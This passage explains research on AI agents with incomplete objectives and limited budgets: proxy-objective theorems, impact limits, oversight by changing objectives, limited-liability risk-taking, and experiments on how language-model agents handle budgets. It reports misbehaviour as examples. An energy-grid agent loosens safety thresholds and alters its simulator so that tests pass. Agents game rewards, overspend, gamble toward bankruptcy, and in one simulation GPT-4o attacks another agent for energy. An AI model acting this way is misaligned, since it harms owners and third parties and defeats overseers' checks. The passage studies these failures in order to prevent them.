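Asking protects the owner only if their answer depends on the facts. Eckersley is particularly concerned about decision-support tools that people are too slow to question. Suppose the owner approves every request unread. Seven times out of ten, the robot will spend £9,000 on inspections worth £2,000. On average, the owner ends up £1,600 worse off than if the robot had skipped the ten welds without asking. If the owner reads some requests, decides those correctly and approves the rest unread, asking leaves them better off only if they read at least about a third, even before counting the interruptions.

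The theory supports this objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the person's response has nothing to do with whether the action is good, the robot never does better by waiting for it than by making its own best choice. Their example of an unsuitable supervisor is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch. Sending fewer requests may help, since an owner who gets one a week is more likely to read it than one who gets 50 a day. Asking the owner to pick from a list of options with prices may also help, because that is harder to do without reading than clicking "approve".

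If nobody answers, the robot needs a default action. Russell's advice to leave other things unchanged suggests finishing the walkway and leaving the remaining £1,100 unspent. Silence should not count as approval, because going ahead without an answer loses £1,600 on average, while skipping the welds loses nothing. But if the robot finds a serious crack at three in the morning, waiting until the owner wakes up leaves traffic on a damaged bridge. The owner therefore has to decide beforehand which actions the robot may take alone, such as closing a lane.

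### Questions the agent doesn't know to ask

The value-of-asking calculation uses the agent's own estimates, so an agent with bad estimates will ask at the wrong times. If the robot puts the chance of a steel fault at 0.1% instead of 30%, it will value the question at £11 and may never ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. An underconfident agent is ineffective, so in their model the agent does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The model covers only a single decision, and keeping an agent suitably uncertain about its objective as it learns is a further problem.

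Mistakes about cost have a similar effect. If the robot thinks a weld under the deck costs £90 to inspect, it expects the whole job to cost £1,800 and has no problem to report. The first bill for £900 brings its spending to £1,800 with nine welds left. A robot with a £1,000 trigger then has to stop and ask, because the trigger depends on the bill and not on the robot's forecast, but by then the owner has lost £700.

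The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a robot that wrongly expects each of those welds to cost £3,000 will skip them without spending anything, and no spending level will trigger a question. So the owner also needs the robot to report every goal it drops, the cost it assumed, and where that figure came from. An owner who sees "£3,000 each, estimated, no quote obtained" can ring a hire firm and check.

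## Can a designer list everything that a goal uses up?

A robot can report only the costs it tracks, and pricing and budgets have the same limitation. Suppose the bridge robot can inspect a walkway weld for £10 with traffic running, or for £8 if it closes a lane. Each closure costs drivers £30 in lost time, but nobody has told the robot to count that. A robot that maximises net benefit will close the lane for all 90 walkway welds, which saves the owner £180 and costs drivers £2,700. A £2,000 budget doesn't prevent this, because none of the £2,700 appears on the owner's bill.

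The owner could add drivers' time to the list of costs, but the list might still leave out noise or the birds nesting under the deck. Researchers call the measurable objective that an agent gets, in place of everything the principal (here, the owner) cares about, a "proxy objective".

### Why the agent uses up whatever the list leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this with a mathematical model. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the principal wants more of each. The agent can reduce an attribute. Lost time, for example, is a reduction in drivers' free time. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible level, $b_i$.

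The principal's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute of the state $s$. A second function, $C(s)$, also increases with every attribute and measures how much of the shared resources the state uses. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, so once $C(s)$ reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

The proxy objective includes only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and increases with each of those $J$. The agent gradually changes the world until the proxy score is as high as the limit allows, which is full pursuit of the goal.

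Theorem 1 states that if the world settles at some final state $s^*$, then every unlisted attribute $k$ ends at its minimum:

$$s^*_k = b_k.$$

The proof is short. Suppose the agent has finished optimizing, but an unlisted attribute is still above its minimum. The agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the agent hadn't finished. The agent will therefore lower an unlisted attribute if it has a use for the resources that the attribute takes up, even if it has no reason to dislike the attribute.

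Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off, because the minimum may be tolerable. If the law allowed at most ten lane closures, the drivers would lose at most £300. A hard rule like this raises $b_k$, but somebody has to think of the attribute before they can write the rule.

### Ranking posts on a website

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a program that decides which posts a website's users see. The designer cares about four things: income from advertising ($A$), the quality of users' interactions ($B$), the variety of the posts ($C$) and the wellbeing of the community ($D$). Utility is their sum, and users' limited attention restricts them to

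$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

Suppose also that none of the four attributes can fall below zero. The example doesn't specify this, but the model requires that lowering an attribute always frees attention, and lowering one below zero would use up attention instead.

The program does best with an even split, which gives 5 of each attribute and a total of 20. But wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and advertising income is easy, so the designers reward the program only for $A$ and $B$. It ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a total of 14.1.

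Whether this is a loss depends on where the website started and the path it took. A website that started from the even split loses 5.9. One that started with 3 of everything had a total of 12 and left much of its users' attention unused, so it gains 2.1. To see why the path matters, suppose the website starts with plenty of variety and wellbeing but little income or interaction, and the program shifts attention evenly from income and interaction to variety and wellbeing.

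| Level of $A$ and of $B$ | Level of $C$ and of $D$ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works very well for the first half of the run. Near the end, the program does damage by giving up the last whole unit of variety and of wellbeing to gain 0.07 more of each thing it counts. A designer who tested the program only briefly would see utility and the proxy score rise together.

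Real recommendation systems are a documented case of shifting harm onto others in this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that ranking by engagement contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. The company collects the advertising income, while its users and the public suffer most of the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work as evidence that the ranking contributes to this harm, but they don't measure how much.

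### When the loss has no floor

On the website, the zero minimums limit how bad things can get. Theorem 2 identifies when no such limit exists. For every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worth less than $u$.

If the condition holds, fully pursuing any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the condition fails, an agent can pursue at least one incomplete proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

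Suppose a maintenance robot divides its effort between inspecting welds, which its objective includes, and clearing drains, which the objective omits. Moving one unit of effort from drains to welds raises the level of weld inspection by 1 and lowers the level of drain clearing by 1. Each job at level $x$ contributes $-2^{-x}$ to the owner's utility, so each further unit of improvement adds half as much utility as the last, and each further unit of neglect removes twice as much as the last.

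| Units moved from drains to welds | Contribution of welds | Contribution of drains | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −8 | −8.1 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −1,024 | −1,024 |

If the drains could deteriorate by only three units, the loss would stop at −8.1, but without a minimum it never stops. The condition would fail if a unit of effort were always worth the same in both jobs, because the robot could then move effort forever without changing the total.

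### Where the theorems don't apply

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on the agent lowering something unlisted to make room for something listed. Many things people care about don't compete with the listed ones in this way. Letting the bridge's paint peel doesn't help a robot scan a weld, so the robot has no reason to let it peel, even if nobody listed the paint.

The theorems also assume that the proxy score can always rise if the agent finds more resources. Advertising income fits this assumption well, but a count of inspected welds stops at 100. Once the robot has closed the lane for the last walkway weld, it gains nothing from another closure, so the drivers lose £2,700 rather than everything they have. Goals that can be finished are safer for this reason, unless the agent keeps trying to become more certain of success, as the broom did with the cauldron.

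The theorems also assume that the program pursues its proxy in full. A program that stopped when $A$ and $B$ reached 6 would leave the website with a total of 19.5, close to the best possible. Finally, the proxy must stay the same throughout, so neither theorem covers a principal who notices the damage and changes the objective.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even listing everything a goal uses up may not be enough. The paper responds partly to a criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy may also count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

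An agent with such a proxy at least heads for states where nobody could raise one attribute without lowering another. But some of those states may be terrible, and Cross and colleagues prove that for any of them, some proxy that rises with every attribute would lead an agent there. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With some weightings of the two, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as it can, and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

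How bad this is depends on how wrong the weights are. If the website's program counted all four attributes but gave $A$ and $B$ three times the weight of the others, it would reach a total of 17.9. With ten times the weight, it would reach 15.5. Both are better than the 14.1 from leaving two attributes out, so a rough guess at a weight can be much better than nothing. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that disastrous proxies exist, not how likely designers are to produce one.

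Testing may not reveal the problem either. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that sets two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. Its values match the humans' for three of the combinations, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there are over a million combinations, and a test that allowed even one mismatch could still pass an agent that scores the crash highest.

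Adding an item to the list is also risky when the item is only a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate goal. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for finishing a job and then needs about 1,000 steps before it can finish another, so it averages 0.1 points a step. If the designer adds 5 points for each step with a full battery, the robot earns more by staying on its charger permanently.

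### Holding everything else steady

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is an impact limit, which in its simplest form requires the agent to leave every unlisted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the listed attributes correctly. If the website starts with 3 of everything and the program must leave $C$ and $D$ alone, it can raise $A$ and $B$ to about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, compared with 14.1 without the limit.

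The agent has to protect things that nobody has named, so researchers try to limit change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, which penalises large differences between the likely states of the world and what they would have been if the agent had never existed. But some large differences are the purpose of the job. If the bridge robot reports a serious crack, the owner may close the bridge and cut off a village, which wouldn't have happened without the robot. A penalty on every large change would discourage the robot from making that report.

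An impact limit also preserves a bad starting point. A website that starts with 1 each of $A$ and $B$ and 7 each of $C$ and $D$ has already used all its users' attention. If the program can't change variety or wellbeing, it can't improve anything, and the total stays at 16.

### Changing the objective along the way

The second remedy is for the principal to regularly check the state of the world, then keep the objective, replace it or switch the agent off. Unlike asking, this doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is missing.

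Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the agent destroys a huge amount of something unlisted for a tiny gain on something listed before the first review. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add an assumption that the agent is "efficient". *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, explains that such an agent may reduce unlisted attributes as a side effect of its work but never without purpose.

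The principal should then list whatever currently brings the most utility for the shared resource it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this quantity an attribute's sensitivity:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

On the website, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, which is 1/2 at level 1 and 1/14 at level 7. The principal should start with an objective that lists $A$ and $B$, and withdraw it when all four attributes reach level 5.

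This works only if the agent makes small changes between reviews. If $A$ and $B$ rise by one unit each between reviews, the principal can stop the program at the best total, 20. If they rise by six units each, they reach 7 by the next review and the total is back at 16, where it began. The agent must also not prevent the principal from changing the objective.

Combining the two remedies can reach the best state. The principal lists the most and least sensitive attributes and has the agent hold the others steady. If the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, listing $A$ and $C$ brings both to 5, and then listing $B$ and $D$ brings those to 5 as well. But the combination has the requirements of both remedies, and it assumes that the principal can see all four levels at every review. The designers left wellbeing out because they couldn't measure it, and monthly reviews of the website don't make it easier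 to measure.

### Whether a tight budget reduces the harm

If the damage comes from pursuing an incomplete objective too far, limiting how far the agent can go should help. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the strongest theoretical case for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that score only outcomes, not actions. In their illustration, a software agent maintains the code for an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could have done neither, and would have left the grid more or less as it was.

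A designer can forbid any particular trick after thinking of it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to forbid in advance. If $r^*$ is what the designer really wants and $\hat r$ is the proxy, they prove that a safe proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about $r^*$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

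Here $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any one exact outcome. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average result, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and spread of the results when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective. The last factor measures the gap between the lowest acceptable result and the results of an arbitrary objective, and roughly reflects the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The formula divides by $p$ because most exact outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs many alternatives.

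The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a billion, it is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome for a coding agent, multiplied by millions or billions of alternatives. That would be too much to supply, but in their simplified case a bound that large requires safe outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare.

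The theorem also treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a similar one. A second version groups similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to stay large because they assume a whole group is about as hard to reach as a single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on". They also leave open whether their results apply to systems that stop learning before deployment.

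Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. If some default behaviours are better than others, there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation that beat the default, however little information the designer can supply. But the agent has to stay close to that default behaviour, and the theorem doesn't specify how close. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the limit, so a cautious designer will have to give up some benefit.

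However, limiting how far behaviour departs from a default is different from limiting spending. A spending cap makes anything that doesn't count as spending more attractive. Suppose the bridge robot inspects as many walkway welds as its budget allows. Closing the lane saves £2 a weld, but the robot does this only when it must.

| Budget | Welds inspected | Lane closures | Cost to drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
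| £80 | 10 | 10 | £300 |
| £400 | 50 | 50 | £1,500 |
| £720 | 90 | 90 | £2,700 |
| £810 | 90 | 45 | £1,350 |
| £900 | 90 | 0 | £0 |

The table partly supports both sides of the dispute. Cutting the budget from £900 to £720 costs drivers £2,700, because the robot does the same work at their expense. Cutting it further, to £80, protects them because the robot does less of everything. The harm from a budget cut may be greater when the agent doesn't suffer the later consequences. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) points out that an agent's losses can end with its task while the principal's continue.

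A tight budget is therefore safer when it covers everything the agent might use in place of money, including other people's time, or when it is so small that the agent can do little. An owner who can't list all the substitutes can still look for signs of them. If the owner expected 90 inspections to cost £900 and the bill is £720, the owner has reason to check whether the agent used something else in place of the other £180.

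## Does a shrinking budget change how much risk an agent takes?

The bridge robot stops work when its money runs out, but the owner still has to pay for whatever it damaged. If the robot's score counts losses only up to the money it had left, then once it is down to £100, causing £5,000 of damage lowers its score no more than causing £100 of damage. Economists call this limited liability. Shareholders have it too, since they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't owe the rest of a failed company's debts.

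In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) analyze how limited liability affects an agent instructed only to maximize expected reward. The agent sometimes seeks risk and sometimes avoids it, depending on how much budget and how many decisions it has left.

### How the budget enters the score

The agent works in rounds. In each round it chooses an action, chance determines the outcome $Y$, and the outcome brings a reward $R(Y)$, which may be negative. The reward is added to the agent's budget $b$, which can't fall below zero:

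$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \max(-b_{t-1},\, R(Y)).$$

If the budget reaches zero, the task ends and the agent earns nothing more. A constrained Markov decision process tracks cost separately from reward. Here a single number tracks both, as in a trading account where each profit or loss changes how much the trader can risk next.

Because the budget stops at zero, the agent can't lose more than it has. For any budget above zero, the reward it actually experiences is the "clipped" reward

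$$\tilde R(Y,b) = \max(-b,\, R(Y)).$$

With a budget of 10, for example, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as 10. The value of taking action $a$ is then

$$q(b,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(Y_a,b)\big] + \sum_{b'>0} \Pr(b' \mid b,a)\, v(b'),$$

where $v(b')$ is what the agent can expect to earn in later rounds if it starts them with budget $b'$. The clipped reward ignores losses beyond the budget, which favours gambling. The sum favours caution, because the agent earns the later rewards only if it survives this round.

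### An assistant with an impatient user

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If the total falls to zero, the user leaves. A satisfied response adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100.

The assistant can ask for more detail, which always gets a neutral response. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them 10% of the time, for an expected reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. Or it can give an extreme, very detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied 5% of the time, for an expected reward of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$.

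Now suppose the budget is 10 and one round is left. Either bad response loses the assistant 10, so the moderate answer scores $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$ and the extreme answer scores $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$. The assistant therefore switches to the extreme answer. Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows how long the effect lasts.

| Budget in the last round | Asking | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
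|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

The principal has no such protection and bears the full loss, so it loses an average of 2.5 points from the switch when the budget is 10. The assistant expects more from its last round with a budget of 10 than with 100, because it has less to lose.

With many rounds left, the same low budget makes the assistant careful. Later rounds are worth about 7 points each, so with 200 left, a 5% risk of losing the user means an expected loss of about 70 points. The assistant can avoid that risk by asking for more detail, which gives up only 8 points now. With ten rounds left, the expected loss is about 3.5 points, so the risk isn't worth avoiding. This rough estimate understates how many rounds must remain before caution is the better choice, because asking adds only 1 to the budget. Starting from 10,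 the assistant has to ask 11 times before it could survive a dissatisfied response. In the paper's calculations, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

### When the agent is neutral, cautious or reckless

The theorems extend this pattern beyond the assistant. An agent with a large enough budget is neutral, meaning it picks the action with the highest expected reward and ignores the chance of running out. The budget is always large enough if it equals the largest possible loss or gain times the number of rounds left. For the assistant with ten rounds left, that is 1,000, but it may need much less, as the last-round figure of just over 50 shows.

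An agent with a low budget and a long future takes the action most likely to get it through the next round, provided that

$$\hat\beta \ge \frac{\hat\varepsilon + \bar v - \underline v}{\bar v}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the smallest amount by which the safest action improves the chance of surviving the round, and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the largest immediate reward the agent gives up by choosing it. $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ are the highest and lowest values of the later rounds across all possible budgets. More rounds make $\bar v$ larger. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the gap between $\bar v$ and $\underline v$ usually grows more slowly than $\bar v$, because an agent can rebuild a low budget in a few rounds and then play normally. If so, even a slight gain in safety satisfies the condition when there are enough rounds. That argument is informal, and it fails if a low budget can't be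 rebuilt. Another theorem gives a similar condition for choosing the action most likely to get the agent to the end of the task.

Close to the end, an agent with a low enough budget gambles. It ranks actions only by their good outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and ignores the size of the possible loss. For the assistant, these scores are 9.5 for the extreme answer, 9 for the moderate one and 1 for asking.

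### Why a bigger penalty doesn't help

A designer who notices the extreme answers might raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 10,000. This lowers the extreme answer's true expected reward from 4.5 to −490.5. But an assistant with a budget of 10 counts any loss above 10 as 10, so the answer still scores 9 in the last round.

The designer could instead add a fixed penalty for running out of budget and exempt it from the clipping. Researchers have tried something similar in "survival bandits", simulated games in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain results until its budget is gone. In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024), more runs survived when the agent put more weight on avoiding ruin, and a designer could adjust that weight to balance survival against the average budget.

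For the assistant, though, this penalty discourages the moderate answer more than the extreme one, when it should do the reverse. With a budget of 10, the moderate answer has a 10% chance of driving the user away, compared with 5% for the extreme answer. A penalty above 160 points makes the assistant ask for more detail in the last round. No fixed penalty makes it choose the moderate answer, because the penalty is the same whether the loss exceeds the budget by 10 or by 90.

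Rewards can do more than penalties. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can always steer the agent away from an action with a bad outcome if another action has none of the same possible outcomes. The designer raises the reward for the other action's outcomes until the agent prefers that action. Asking the user a question leads only to a neutral response, so raising the reward for that response from 1 to more than 9 is enough to make the agent ask in the last round, though the user then gets a question instead of an answer.

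Getting the moderate answer this way is harder. A higher reward for satisfying the user doesn't help, because the extreme answer satisfies the user more often. With a budget of 10, the designer would have to give the assistant a positive reward for leaving the user dissatisfied. This difficulty comes from assuming that the designer can score outcomes but not actions. A designer who could see which kind of answer the assistant chose could give a smaller reward for extreme ones.

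Extending the agent's planning horizon can also reduce gambling. A principal may care about hundreds of future conversations while the agent plans for only the next few, perhaps because looking further ahead takes too much computing. The number of extra rounds the agent must plan for before it prefers a safer action is roughly inversely proportional to how much that action improves its chance of survival. But a longer horizon can make the agent too careful. The assistant that asks 11 questions in a row earns 11 points, whereas moderate answers would have been worth an average of 77 to the principal if the user had stayed.

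### Gambling when the safe option leads to ruin

An agent can also gamble when it takes the full loss from failure into account. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied an agent that chooses between a safe and a risky action and incurs a separate penalty if its resources run out. The agent gives later rewards and losses slightly less weight than immediate ones.

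In one of Chen's settings, where the agent can grow, the safe action adds 1 unit. The risky action has a 65% chance of adding 24 units and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still chooses the safe action until it has 30 units, because it would not survive a loss before then.

In another example, both actions lose units on average. The safe action always loses 16. The risky action has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. The agent takes the safe action while it has plenty of units, but gambles when it has 16 or fewer, because the safe action would then ruin it immediately. The 100,000-unit penalty for ruin doesn't deter it, since ruin is certain eventually and only a win can postpone it. A robot with too little charge to reach its charger by the usual route might try a risky shortcut for a similar reason.

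Chen found that agents gambled when close to ruin in all 69 settings tested with a shrinking budget. Counting every loss in full is therefore not enough to prevent this gambling. The agent also needs a safe alternative, such as permission to stop and hand the job back before its budget runs out.

### What language models do when they run low

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested a small version of the problem on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always paid $1 and a gold coin that was equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ended if the money ran out. If the balance can't fall below zero and there are three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, it is better to start with silver.

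OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When told to take as much time as they needed, all three chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, always chose silver.

The paper presents these results as illustrations and doesn't claim statistical significance. The prompt also leaves open whether a player who loses the first gold flip still owes $9. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash described a balance of −$9, and silver is the right choice if that debt counts. In the long game, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right choice by counting the whole $10 loss, although in the short game it had assumed the balance couldn't fall below zero. So its switch to silver doesn't show that it weighed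 survival against limited liability.

In a newer test, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play poker. Their paper, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, reports how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised the stakes early. Most models took fewer risks when the researchers reduced one player's chips and left everything else alone. Most also took fewer risks when the compulsory bets rose for everyone, though Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. However, poker is a poor test of limited liability, because a player with few chips can lose only those chips but can also win only a matching amount from each opponent.

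Older and smaller models have sometimes done the reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that kept an average of 10% of every bet. With bets fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its bet once and in 85% when it could choose again every round. The theory of rational agents doesn't predict this chasing of losses. The models could normally bet only money they had, so they bore their losses in full, and a rational player who knew the odds wouldn't have played.

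An agent that is running out of energy may also attack others. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which two agents began next to each other with little energy and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, and GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. These percentages are consistent with just six trials per model, so they are weak evidence of how often any model would behave this way. They suggest that the wording of the task can matter as much as the shortage.

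### People who can't pay for the harm they do

Economists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court awards against it. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. As a result, people take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and they take too little care while doing them.

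Suppose a contractor with £30,000 has a 10% chance of causing £100,000 of damage to a bridge. Extra care would cost the contractor £2,000 in effort and halve the chance of damage. The care is worth taking because it prevents £5,000 of damage on average. But if the contractor is liable for the damage, it can pay at most £30,000, so care reduces its expected payment only from £3,000 to £1,500. That saving is less than the £2,000 the care costs, so the contractor doesn't take it.

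A negligence rule can change this decision. The contractor then owes nothing if it took proper care, so the £2,000 of effort saves it the whole £3,000. Shavell shows that negligence rules reduce the problem for this reason, although *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks the rules the other way when care costs money instead of effort. A similar approach for an AI agent is to judge what it did as well as how things turned out, as the principal does by checking whether the assistant sent an extreme answer.

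Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks that carry over to agents. Compulsory insurance makes people pay for the expected harm through their premiums, but if the insurer can't see how careful they are, they may take even less care than before. A minimum asset requirement keeps out people who could never pay for the damage, but also some who should be allowed in. For example, a $2 million minimum would exclude a smaller chemical firm that would willingly pay for the $100,000 of harm it causes on average. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) later finds the same two weaknesses. Courts can also extend liability to someone with more money and some control over the activity, such as an employer.

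The comparison understates what designers can do, because a designer can write the whole loss into an agent's objective, whereas a court can't make a contractor care about losing money it doesn't have.

### Changing the objective or the budget

Counting losses beyond the budget is the most direct remedy. When its score includes the full losses, the assistant with a budget of 10 again rates the moderate answer at 7 and the extreme one at 4.5. The designer needs an estimate of losses that arrive after the task ends, such as a repair bill a month later, and these are easy to overlook.

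A reserve can have the same effect if the agent's score includes it. Suppose the principal adds a reserve of 100 points to the assistant's 10, and the assistant can lose these points but can't use them to prolong the conversation. The assistant now loses the full 100 points if the response is very dissatisfied, so it chooses the moderate answer in the last round. If the reserve pays the principal's bills without affecting the score, the assistant's choice doesn't change.

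The designer can also make the agent stop before the budget is empty by allowing only actions whose worst loss the remaining budget can cover. With a budget of 10, the assistant could then only ask for more detail or hand the conversation back. This prevents losses larger than the remaining budget but gives up some useful work, since the moderate answer was worth 7 on average. Ending the task when the budget falls to a higher figure, such as 50, doesn't solve the problem if losses past that line don't count, because an assistant with 60 will behave just as it did with 10 when the line was at zero.

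These conclusions come from a simplified model with a single resource, in which the agent knows every probability and reward and always finds the best plan. Knowing the probabilities may matter least, because in Chen's similar model an agent that learned by trial and error ended up with nearly the same valuations as one that knew them. Perfect planning matters more, because the reasoning models in the coin game stopped gambling when they had to answer quickly, and the slot-machine players gambled when, according to the theory, they should have stopped.

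Another difference is that good outcomes refill the budget in the model but don't refill many real budgets. A user's goodwill or a trading account can recover, but an agent never gets back the tokens it has spent. An agent that fails unless it finishes before its tokens run out is therefore closer to Chen's declining case. If careful work would use too many tokens, a long shot may be its best remaining option unless it can stop and report the problem.

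## Do AI agents keep to their budgets?

An owner who writes a £2,000 limit into a robot's instructions relies on the robot to track its spending and stop in time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents built on language models often fail to do this. None of the experiments let an agent make real purchases, but they distinguish several ways an agent can fail: it may misjudge what the job will cost, use its budget badly, ignore the limit, or never look it up.

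*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the plainest test of whether instructions alone keep an agent within its budget. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing short programs that operate simulated apps. The prompt stated the total budget, and a message after every turn stated what was left. With 36 turns allowed, the 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3.5 completed the task within budget in 37% of runs, and the 4-billion-parameter version did so in 19%. Some of the failures occurred because the models couldn't do the task. But when the limit was on tokens, the larger version stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs, whether or not it solved the task. Both models are small, and a stronger one might keep to its budget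 more often.

### Predicting the rest of the bill

An agent that can't tell how much of its budget the rest of a job will use can't know when to give up or ask for more. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), answering questions that need several searches (Search-R1), fixing faults in real software projects (SWE-bench), and running a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space.

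Each model first did the task while the researchers recorded every step and the resources it used. They then replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after every turn except the last. At each pause, the model saw the history so far and a summary of the resources it had used. It had to give a range for the resources it would still use or answer "impossible", meaning the run could no longer succeed within the budget. Because the model made its forecasts during a replay, the tokens it used for them did not count toward the task, but the forecasts also had no effect on what the agent did.

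For a run that succeeded, a forecast from $l$ to $h$ of a true remaining cost $R$ scores

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{h-l}{R}\Big)$$

if $R$ is inside the range, and zero otherwise. If the rest of the run really took 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing because it is too wide to be useful, and 600 to 900 scores nothing because it misses.

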